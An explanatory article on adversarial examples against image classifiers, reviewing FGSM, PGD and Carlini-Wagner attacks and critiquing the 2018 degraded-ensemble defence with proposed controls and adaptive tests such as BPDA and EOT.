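# Ensembles of degraded neural networks as a defence against adversarial examples

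## Adversarial examples, attackers and ensembles

A degraded ensemble is a defence for image classifiers, which are programs that take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". It is meant to protect them against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. The ensemble combines several neural networks, each deliberately weakened, for example by blurring or shrinking the picture before it enters the network, or by storing the network's weights at low precision. The designer hopes that the weakening removes the attacker's small changes, and that a vote among the networks restores the accuracy lost through weakening. *Ensemble of Degraded Artificial Intelligence Modules Against Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a version in which every network trains on degraded images. Whether it is reasonable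 to expect this defence to work depends on how attackers find their changes, so this section describes the attacks first.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), 3,072 numbers in all, and most files store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Call the list x. The network turns x into one raw score per class, the logits z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

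$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for three classes become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the network does on an image x whose correct label is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct class. This loss is zero when p_y is 1 and grows as p_y shrinks. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL(x, y), and changes the image so that the loss rises. For the small colour picture, this gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each brightness value,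 giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

Most experiments in this field use three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs at the same size, but they are divided into 100 classes, which makes them much harder to classify.

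### Why small changes work

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would change a network's answer, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of an original and an altered picture that look identical to a person, although a network labels one "panda" and the other something else.

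Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than changes computed for that network. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, the digits became hardly readable, but the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Changes computed for the network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

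*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the difference to the way small changes add up in a weighted sum. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the attacker may shift each input by at most ε. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, that is about 96m. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of n, and is about 1.7m here if the weights are all of similar size. An adversarial change is therefore faint at every pixel but coordinated across all of them. Degradation is appealing as a defence because a blur or coarse rounding might disrupt this coordination, so that the network still recognises the cat.

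### Norms and budgets

An attacker with no limits could simply replace the cat with a truck, so every test of a defence has to fix how much the attacker may change. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of differences between the altered image and the original. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

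The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use.

The standard budget on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is an L-infinity norm of 8/255, which is eight of an image file's 255 brightness levels, or about 3% of the range. An attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can change every other colour value in the image independently by the same amount. Changing every value by the full eight levels produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a change of about 2.3 levels per value if spread evenly, or 127 levels if concentrated on a single value. Results under different norms or budgets are not comparable, and a robustness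 figure cannot be interpreted without its budget.

Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within the limits set by either norm. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* but still defend the norms, arguing that a model that fails under such small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

### Three attacks

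The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

FGSM moves every input value by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, and needs only one gradient computation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that FGSM with a budget of 0.3 reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

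A single long step relies on the gradient staying roughly the same along the way, which in a deep network it often does not. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which for the L-infinity norm clips each value to within ε of the original and into the valid range. The attack starts from a random point inside the budget, and a careful tester repeats it from several starting points. Mądry and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images, and the runs ended at many different perturbations but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured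 that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became the default test.

Both methods fix the budget and push the loss up. The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reverses the problem and looks for the smallest change that succeeds. Given a wrong class t that the attacker wants, its L2 version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z(x')_i - z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

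With κ set to zero, f is positive while any other class has a higher logit than t, and zero otherwise. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by that margin, so the network makes a more confident mistake. The constant c weights f relative to the distortion. If c is too small, the attack leaves the image unchanged, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than necessary, so a binary search is used to find a small c that still works. Using logits matters because the probabilities of a very confident network round to exactly 1 and 0 in floating-point arithmetic, and the gradient through them disappears.

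Carlini and Wagner's attack made the network assign a randomly chosen wrong class to every test image, with an average L2 change of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. The attack gives the size of the change for each image, so researchers can also use it to measure how much larger a change a defence forces the attacker to make, even when every attack still succeeds.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute all the gradients above. A black-box attacker may see only the output probabilities or the final label, and may have a limited number of queries. Black-box attackers can still exploit transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues tested six small MNIST models and found transfer rates between 2% and 87%, depending on the pair. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to networks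 learning similar weights when trained on the same task, so that a perturbation direction that fools one network tends to fool another.

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how much the attacker's access can change a result. They used adversarial training, meaning that the network learned from PGD examples instead of clean images. All the attacks below have a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
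|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separate copy with the same training | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Anyone who had run only the last of these attacks would have concluded that the network was almost immune.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their access to the weights. A static attack ignores the defence; typically, the tester makes adversarial examples for an undefended network and feeds them to the defended one. An adaptive attack uses the design of the defence to target its weak points. For example, an adaptive attack on a blurring defence includes the blur in the gradient computation. If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker can compute gradients through a smooth approximation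 of it (backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA). If the defence draws random numbers, the attacker can average gradients over many draws (expectation over transformation, EOT). Such techniques exist because many defences turned out to rely on gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should work even against an attacker who knows that it blurs its images. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it is public except a small key that the owner can easily replace. Fresh random numbers at each use can serve as this key, but the use of blur can't. They consider tests against static attacks necessary but very weak evidence that a defence works. Even sincere adaptive tests are often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks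 to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although the designers of nearly all of them had run adaptive tests.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Nobody can try every allowed perturbation, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the share of images that the model would classify correctly under all of them. A better attack can lower the measured figure.

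The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and corrects its figures when someone finds a stronger attack. As of April 2026 it listed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The top CIFAR-10 entry had clean and robust accuracies of 93.68% and 73.71%, and the top CIFAR-100 entry had 75.22% and 42.66%. AutoAttack alone can overestimate the robustness of a defence built around an existing network. It gave one CIFAR-10 entry a robust accuracy of 71.28%, which fell to 64.20% once testers added examples transferred from the network that the entry's designers had started from.

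Robust models usually have lower clean accuracy, but papers tend to omit the comparison with undefended models that would show how much lower. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models. Their clean accuracy was lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For a degraded ensemble, the corresponding baseline is the same set of networks without the degradation.

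### Ensembles and the four assumptions

An ensemble merges the outputs of several models into one decision, usually by averaging their probabilities or by majority vote. The gain comes from errors that do not coincide. Take three classifiers that are each wrong on 20% of images, independently of one another. A majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of images. If all three are wrong on the same images, the vote is still wrong on 20%. Averaging follows the same logic. If each of M models has a random error of variance σ² in its score, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average has an error of variance

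$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

Adding models shrinks the second term but does not change the first. Networks that start from different random weights make partly different mistakes, so averaging their outputs usually raises clean accuracy.

An attacker, however, can make an ensemble's members err together more often than they would by chance. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve MNIST networks from different random starts and attacked their average with FGSM at a budget of 0.25. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the images, compared with 89.4% for a single network of the same type. Examples made for only one of the twelve still fooled the ensemble 87.9% of the time. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports better results, with ensembles more accurate under attack than single classifiers on both MNIST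 and CIFAR-10. Part of that advantage may come from weak attacks, since the paper attributes one result to the members' gradients pulling the repeated attack towards different maxima and blocking each other.

A degraded ensemble is meant to do better by giving each network its own loss of information. Each network and its degradation form a module, and the defence works only if four assumptions hold.

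1. Degradation removes the perturbation. After the blur, the shrinking or the rounding, too little of the attacker's change remains to alter the module's answer, while enough of the object remains to recognise it. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this adaptively on CIFAR-10. When they cut the colour depth to 3 bits, the average L2 change that an attack needed rose from 0.214 to 0.945, but the attack still succeeded on every image. A small median filter, which smooths the picture, did not raise the needed change at all.
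2. The modules err on different inputs. Each degradation throws away something, and the images that one module gets wrong as a result should be images that most of the others get right.
3. Combining the modules restores accuracy. The vote has to recover what the degradation cost, so that the ensemble comes close to an undegraded network on clean images.
4. An attacker cannot fool enough modules at once. Different mistakes on clean images do not guarantee this, because the attacker chooses the perturbation after studying the modules and can run PGD on their combined loss. It has to be true that no single perturbation within the budget survives enough of the degradations to swing the vote.

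## How the 2018 degraded ensemble was built and tested

Richard Evan Sutanto and Sukho Lee, of Dongseo University in South Korea, set out the design in a journal article, *Ensemble of Degraded Artificial Intelligence Modules Against Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*. They based it on a guess that adversarial examples work because networks learn to rely on fine details, so an attacker can mislead them by altering only fine details. If so, a network trained only on coarse images should be harder to mislead this way.

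### The recipe

Write D₁ to D_K for the chosen degradations and f₁ to f_K for the networks. Building and using the ensemble takes four steps.

1. Choose K degradations that discard different parts of the picture.
2. Train one network per degradation. Network f_k sees D_k(x) in place of every training image x, with the label unchanged.
3. Given a new image, make K copies, degrade each copy in one of the K ways, and pass it to the network that trained on that degradation.
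4. Add the K output vectors, which gives one total per class, and return the class with the largest total:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(D_k(x))_c$$

The last step, which Sutanto and Lee call a vote, sums the modules' output vectors, so it can pick a label when a majority vote would tie. Suppose four modules classify an image of a cat, giving "cat" probabilities of 40%, 70%, 35% and 60%, and "dog" probabilities of 45%, 20%, 40% and 30%. Two modules score each label higher, so a majority vote would tie, but the totals are 2.05 for cat and 1.35 for dog. This example assumes that the output vectors hold probabilities, which the article does not specify. If they hold logits, which have no upper limit, one very confident module can outweigh the other three.

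The argument for summing is that the correct class collects some support from every module, while the attacker's perturbation should push differently trained modules towards different wrong classes, so that the wrong answers average out.

### The four modules

For CIFAR-10, Sutanto and Lee built four modules. One shrinks each image from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarges it again. Two others shrink it to 16×8 or 8×16 pixels before enlarging it, which keeps more detail in one direction than the other. The last module converts the image to greyscale and blurs it with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Each original image has 3,072 brightness values. Shrinking it to 8×8 leaves 192, shrinking it to 16×8 or 8×16 leaves 384, and converting it to greyscale leaves 1,024.

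In the description of the method, every module discards colour, but the description of the experiment mentions greyscale only for the last one. Anyone rebuilding the ensemble has to decide which description to follow. If all four modules worked in greyscale, the three resizing modules kept only 64, 128 and 128 values.

The argument for resizing depends on spatial frequency, the number of times a pattern repeats across the picture. A row of 32 pixels can show at most 16 cycles, and a row of 8 pixels at most 4. When a program shrinks the image by keeping every fourth pixel, patterns too fine for the small image reappear as false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing. For example, a stripe pattern of 9 cycles looks like a single cycle when sampled at 8 points. Sutanto and Lee assume that the attacker's perturbation consists mainly of high frequencies. If so, shrinking scrambles the perturbation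 through aliasing, and a low-pass filter (one that keeps only coarse patterns), applied before enlarging, removes most of what remains. They illustrate the argument with schematic spectra but did not measure the frequencies of their own adversarial examples.

How well this works depends on the resizing method, which they do not specify. If a program averages each block of 4×4 pixels, and the signs of FGSM's shifts within a block are unrelated, the sixteen shifts largely cancel and leave a typical change of ε/4. If the program keeps only one pixel from each block, those pixels retain the full shift of ε. Image libraries offer both methods, often as settings of the same function.

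The three resizing modules also overlap in the information they keep. With block averaging, the 8×8 image is an average of neighbouring pairs in either the 16×8 or the 8×16 image, so the 8×8 module has no information that the other two lack. Any coarse pattern that survives shrinking to 8×8 also survives the other two resizings. This counts against the hope that no single perturbation can pass through enough of the degradations at once.

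### A blur of 0.1

For the greyscale module, Sutanto and Lee report a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and give no unit. Image software normally measures the standard deviation σ in pixels. The weight of a pixel at distance d, relative to the central pixel, is then

$$\frac{w(d)}{w(0)} = e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

For the nearest neighbour, d = 1, so with σ = 0.1 its weight relative to the central pixel is e^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². A white pixel would brighten a black one next to it by that fraction of the full range, which is about 20 billion billion times smaller than a single brightness level. Even software that spreads the Gaussian over the area of each pixel would give a neighbour only about three ten-millionths of the total weight. By contrast, the nearest neighbour has 14% of the central pixel's weight at σ = 0.5 and 61% at σ = 1.

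So if the unit is the pixel, the module is a greyscale network with no blur. Converting to greyscale does little to an FGSM perturbation. With the usual weights for red, green and blue (0.299, 0.587 and 0.114), a shift of ε in the same direction in all three colours changes the grey value by the full ε, and shifts with unrelated signs still change it by 59% of ε on average. Sutanto and Lee also expect removing colour to have only a small effect, because the spatial pattern of the perturbation stays intact.

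The 0.1 could also be, for example, a fraction of the image's width, which would make σ 3.2 pixels and the blur heavy. Neither the article's formula nor the module's accuracy shows which reading is correct. The formula defines σ as the standard deviation of the training images, which measures brightness rather than distance. The loss of colour and a heavy blur could each have lowered the accuracy.

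### The results

Sutanto and Lee trained the modules and an ordinary network for 10 and for 20 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training images, and then tested them on CIFAR-10 images altered with FGSM. These are all the figures they report:

| Model | Accuracy on FGSM examples, 10 epochs | Accuracy on FGSM examples, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no degradation | 62.12% | 63.33% |
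| Module 1: 8×8 | 55.25% | 55.58% |
| Module 2: 16×8 | 58.40% | 56.93% |
| Module 3: 8×16 | 59.43% | 57.61% |
| Module 4: greyscale and blur | 55.67% | 57.43% |
| Ensemble of the four modules | 67.18% | 71.02% |

The ensemble beat the ordinary network by 5.06 percentage points after 10 epochs and by 7.69 after 20. If the test used all 10,000 test images, the choice of images accounts for about 1.3 points either way, which is too little to explain the larger gap. It is unknown how much the scores would vary if the same networks were retrained.

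Each module did worse on adversarial examples than the ordinary network did. The whole gain therefore comes from summing the four modules, which average 56.89% individually and reach 71.02% as an ensemble. When training increased from 10 to 20 epochs, the average module lost 0.30 points but the ensemble gained 3.84, so better modules can't explain the ensemble's improvement. Perhaps the modules' errors came to overlap less, or their confidence shifted, or the adversarial examples differed between the two tests because the attacked network had also trained for longer.

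### What could explain the gain

Sutanto and Lee do not give the attack budget, ε, so the strength of their attack is unknown. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) measured how much accuracy depends on ε by attacking a small MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 98.63%. Under FGSM, the network scored 84.62% at ε = 0.10, 60.20% at 0.15 and 1.72% at 0.30. Under PGD, it scored 32.47% at 0.15 and 0.41% at 0.30. The ordinary network in the 2018 experiment kept 63.33% of its answers under attack, so the attack was probably mild. For comparison, a single CIFAR-10 network with a different architecture scored 17.8% under FGSM at ε = 0.03 in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*.

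It is also unclear which network supplied the gradients. Sutanto and Lee describe each module as resizing "the adversarial images", which suggests a single set of examples for all the models. If they made that set on the ordinary network, that network faced a direct attack while the ensemble faced only transferred examples, a much easier test. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) measured this kind of transfer in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*. They trained MNIST networks on shifted, flipped or rotated images, which discards almost nothing, and tested them on examples made for a network with ordinary training. On average, only 49.53% of the FGSM examples that fooled the original network also fooled the others, so about half of a static attack can fail without any degradation.

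Accuracy gains are easy to get against adversarial examples that were made for a different target. Hummel and colleagues rounded their PGD examples at ε = 0.15 to 16 brightness levels, without retraining the network or attacking the rounding step, and accuracy rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. That is nearly twice the 2018 ensemble's gain, but they present rounding as an illustrative baseline rather than as strong protection.

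The abstract describes the accuracies on normal images as similar, but the article gives no figures for them. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether any module removed the perturbation. The 8×8 module, for example, classifies 55.58% of adversarial examples correctly, and the table is consistent with a clean accuracy of either 58% or 75%. If it is 58%, the attack lowered the module's accuracy by only two or three points, and the shrinking largely worked. If it is 75%, the attack lowered it by almost 20 points, and the shrinking had very little effect.

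The value of the defence also depends on clean accuracy. Suppose one image in a hundred is adversarial and all errors are equally serious. A gain of 7.69 points on the adversarial images then raises overall accuracy by 0.077 points, and a drop of 0.08 points in clean accuracy would cancel it.

Sutanto and Lee did not test an ensemble of undegraded networks, so their results don't show whether the gain came from degrading the images or from summing several networks. Strauss and colleagues, whom they cite, averaged ten undegraded CIFAR-10 networks and raised accuracy under FGSM from 17.8% to between 33.0% and 45.4%, depending on which gradients the attack used. Summing alone could therefore account for far more than 7.69 points.

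Liao and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent test of this question, and their results favour degradation. They built MNIST ensembles from a pool of 72 image transformations, of which 14 can be undone (the shifts, flips and rotations) and 58 can't (among them blurring, coarse rounding, compression and added noise). Under PGD, ensembles with irreversible transformations were around 50% accurate, about ten percentage points higher than those with reversible ones. They conclude that the limited robustness comes mainly from the loss of information and not from the number of networks. However, the irreversible ensembles were tested only on transferred examples, because the attacks designed for the reversible ensembles need to map each perturbation back through the transformation. The result makes it plausible that degradation contributed something in 2018, but it doesn't replace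 the missing comparison, which has to use the same networks, dataset and attack.

The choice of degradations is also weakly justified. Sutanto and Lee chose to degrade mainly spatial detail because He and colleagues had shown that an ensemble defence built on feature squeezing was ineffective. Feature squeezing compares a network's outputs on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a spatially smoothed copy. But spatial smoothing was the weaker of the two squeezing methods, since it did not force an adaptive attacker to make larger changes to the image.

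### Later work and replications

Searches by title, DOI and author name found no replication of the 2018 ensemble, but they were not exhaustive. In *Real-Time Adversarial Attack Detection with Deep Image Prior*, Sutanto and Lee (2020) switch from their ensemble to a different kind of defence, in which they try to detect adversarial examples and reject them. They argue that defences which clean up an image and then classify it do not work against every attack, but they do not cite the ensemble.

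The newer system still relies on blur but deals with the lost accuracy differently. It replaces the several fixed degradations with one network that learns to blur. Part of the network's training loss pulls the output towards a Gaussian-blurred copy of the image, and another part penalises any change in the classifier's response to clean images. The system then sharpens the blurred image slightly, compares the classifier's responses to the sharpened and original images, and treats a large difference as a sign of an attack. The reporting is also better. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, Sutanto and Lee state perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 9/255 and report detection accuracies between 76% and 80%, on a test set where guessing would give 50%. They leave attacks designed to evade the detector to future research.

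### Controls to add

Some newer work has gaps like those in the 2018 article. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists flaws in the evaluation of a defence named Sabre, including no adaptive attack, no tests with parts of the defence removed, and no test with random noise. Someone building a degraded ensemble can avoid most of these gaps with modest extra computing.

1. Report the norm, the budget ε, the scale of the pixel values and the network that supplied the gradients. Then raise ε step by step until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. If it never does, the attack is faulty.
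2. Report clean accuracy for the ordinary network, for every module and for the ensemble.
3. Train four undegraded networks from different random weights and sum their outputs in the same way. If they also reach about 71% on the same examples, the degradation contributed nothing.
4. Train four copies of a single module, say the 8×8 one, from different random weights. Comparing their sum with the mixed ensemble shows whether using different degradations helps.
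5. Remove one module at a time. In the 2018 design this would reveal how much of the gain depends on the greyscale module, which may have had no blur.
6. Add random noise of the same size as the attack, shifting each value up or down by ε at random. A module that loses as much accuracy to this noise as to FGSM is sensitive to noise in general. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 draws per image, as a check that random search succeeds less often than a white-box attack.
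7. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report the spread.
8. Publish the code and the trained weights. Carlini and colleagues mention a review of published defences in which the reviewers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.
9. Use more than FGSM, which Carlini and colleagues say should never be the only attack in an evaluation. In the original tests of Sabre, 100 steps of PGD did less damage than one step of FGSM, a sign that the attack was not working properly.
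10. Attack the complete ensemble, with all the degradations and the final sum inside the gradient computation.

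## Attacking the whole ensemble to test it

An attacker who knows how a degraded ensemble works will include the degradations in their own search and look for a perturbation that still works under all of them, rather than rely on examples made for another network. The designer can run the same search first with existing methods. After breaking thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the necessary tools were already well known but that designers had applied them badly, often by reusing an attack written for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

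### One function and one loss

To the attacker, the ensemble is a single function that takes the original, full-size image and returns one total per class:

$$F(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(D_k(x))$$

The tester writes this function as one program that includes the degradations. Leaving them out can make a defence look stronger than it is, as happened with one defence against changes to a few pixels. Its designers compressed each image by keeping only the strongest frequency patterns and trained a network on the compressed images, so the defence resembles a single module of a degraded ensemble. They then made adversarial examples for an undefended network and found that compression stopped them from working. Tramèr and colleagues instead treated the compression as part of the network and ran an existing attack on the whole, using one that changes as few pixels as it can. On MNIST, the attack needed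 a median of 14.8 pixels, against about 15 for an undefended network, so the compression had given no protection.

The tester also needs a loss to maximise. The simplest choice is the sum of the modules' losses:

$$L_{\text{sum}}(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(f_k(D_k(x)), y)$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each step favours directions that hurt several modules at once. Any module that still classifies the image correctly keeps contributing to the gradient.

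Maximising this loss can also lead an attacker to choose a perturbation that fails over one that succeeds. Suppose four modules each output probabilities for two classes. One perturbation cuts the first module's probability for the correct class to 0.01% and leaves the other three at 90%. The correct class still has a total of 2.70 out of 4, so the ensemble is right, but the summed cross-entropy loss is 9.5. Another perturbation lowers all four modules to 45%. The total is then 1.80 and the ensemble is wrong, but the summed loss is only 3.2.

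Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they found that many published tests had used inconsistent ones. For a degraded ensemble, the margin on the totals is consistent:

$$M(x, y) = \max_{i \neq y} F(x)_i - F(x)_y$$

This loss is positive exactly when the ensemble picks a wrong class. But if the ensemble sums its modules' probabilities, very confident modules leave the loss with almost no gradient. A careful tester therefore runs the attack with both losses and with a margin computed from summed logits, and counts an image as broken if any of these attacks makes the real ensemble misclassify it.

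### What survives shrinking and blurring

Shrinking by averaging, blurring and converting to greyscale are all linear, meaning that each output value is a weighted sum of input values with fixed weights. Gradients pass through linear steps exactly. Suppose a module shrinks a 32×32 image to 8×8 by averaging blocks of 4×4 pixels. Each value u in the small image depends equally on 16 values in the original, so for each of those 16

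$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{16} \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial u}$$

The gradient has the same sign across the whole block. For a single module, the factor of 1/16 makes no difference, because PGD under the L-infinity norm uses only the gradient's sign. So every step moves all 16 pixels in the same direction.

Shrinking cannot remove a perturbation that changes every pixel in a block by the same amount. If the attacker raises all 16 pixels by ε, their average also rises by ε and the perturbation survives in full. That is four times what typically remains of a static FGSM perturbation with unrelated signs. If the attacker raises eight pixels by ε and lowers the other eight by ε, the average stays the same and the perturbation vanishes. An adaptive attacker finds the uniform pattern by following the gradient through the shrinking step, which has the same sign for all 16 pixels.

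Unless some pixels are already close to black or white, an attacker can change all 192 values of the small image at once, each by any amount up to ε, without changing any value in the original by more than ε. At a given L-infinity budget, the module is then exactly as vulnerable as the same network would be if the pictures had been 8×8 from the start. Networks trained on coarse pictures might be harder to fool, but that protection would come from what they learned, not from the shrinking.

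Shrinking by keeping one pixel in sixteen is worse for the defender. The gradient is zero at every discarded pixel, so the attacker changes only the 192 values that are kept, and the shrunken image retains each change at full size. At ε = 8/255, this perturbation has an L2 norm of about 0.43, which is within the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values would give a norm of 1.74.

The same reasoning applies to all four modules of the 2018 ensemble. An attacker can divide the picture into 64 blocks of 4×4 pixels and shift the values in each block by up to ε, equally in red, green and blue. If the three resizing modules use block averaging, they preserve this pattern, because each averages only within these blocks. Converting to greyscale also preserves it, as does the 0.1 blur if the 0.1 is measured in pixels. Under these two conditions, the attacker has 64 independent shifts that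 reach every module at full strength.

A real blur would weaken the pattern without removing it. A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel reduces one-pixel-wide stripes to about 1% of their strength, but stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep 93%. If the 2018 blur had σ = 3.2 pixels, a pattern with one full cycle across the picture would keep about 82%.

None of this proves that 64 shifts are enough to fool four differently trained networks, since fooling different networks might require shifting the same block in opposite directions. To find out, the tester has to run the attack without restricting it to block patterns.

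### Rounding and randomness

Some degradations block gradients. Cutting the colour depth to 3 bits rounds every brightness value to one of eight levels. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it to find an attack. Adversarial examples still exist, because large changes still move pixels from one level to another. Even a linear step such as resizing can block gradients in practice, because image libraries often round the resized picture to whole brightness levels.

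Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced BPDA for such cases. Let g be the step that blocks the gradient and f the network after it. The attacker computes the output f(g(x)) with the real step in place. When working backwards to get the gradient, they replace g with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If g changes the image only a little, the simplest replacement is the function that returns its input unchanged, which gives

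$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x = \hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker rounds the current image, computes the network's gradient at the rounded image, and applies that gradient to the unrounded one. The steps are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more of them. The smooth replacement for rounding must be used only in the backward computation. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward computation too, the attack became much weaker or failed.

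The replacement should also stay close to the real step. If a resizing function rounds its output, the tester should ignore only the rounding in the backward computation and keep the averaging. Without the averaging, the gradient would differ between pixels in the same block, and the real shrinking step would cancel much of the resulting perturbation.

Randomness causes a different problem. If a module adds fresh noise or picks a random crop, each gradient describes only one draw, and a step that helps against that draw may not help against the next. EOT averages over n draws t₁ to tₙ:

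$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\left[L(f(t(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y)$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend starting the attack with the random numbers fixed. If the attack fails even then, it contains an error. Once the attack works, the tester can bring the randomness back gradually and measure how much accuracy it restores.

Athalye and colleagues tested both techniques on degradations like those in these ensembles, using ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. One defence could use any of five image transformations: cropping and rescaling, reduced colour depth, JPEG compression, and two methods that rebuild the picture from incomplete or substituted parts. Its strongest versions had kept accuracy above 60% in the designers' tests. Athalye and colleagues used EOT for the random steps and BPDA for those that blocked gradients, and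 accuracy fell to 0%.

Another defence enlarged each 299×299 image to a random size and placed it at a random position in a 331×331 frame. That gives about 12,500 combinations, and the designers had considered it computationally impossible to attack a large number of them. Their strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0% at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8/255, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the network in all ten random draws. A large number of random settings adds little protection if one perturbation works against nearly all of them.

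### Running the attack to the end

An attack that stops too early makes any defence look stronger than it is. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although one defence took a million steps. They suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often. They also report that at least ten random starting points per image work well. For four modules, 200 steps, ten starts and 1,000 test images, this comes to 8 million gradient computations, and EOT multiplies that by the number of draws. Cutting the test short to save computing time is hard to justify, since a real attacker can run the attack for longer.

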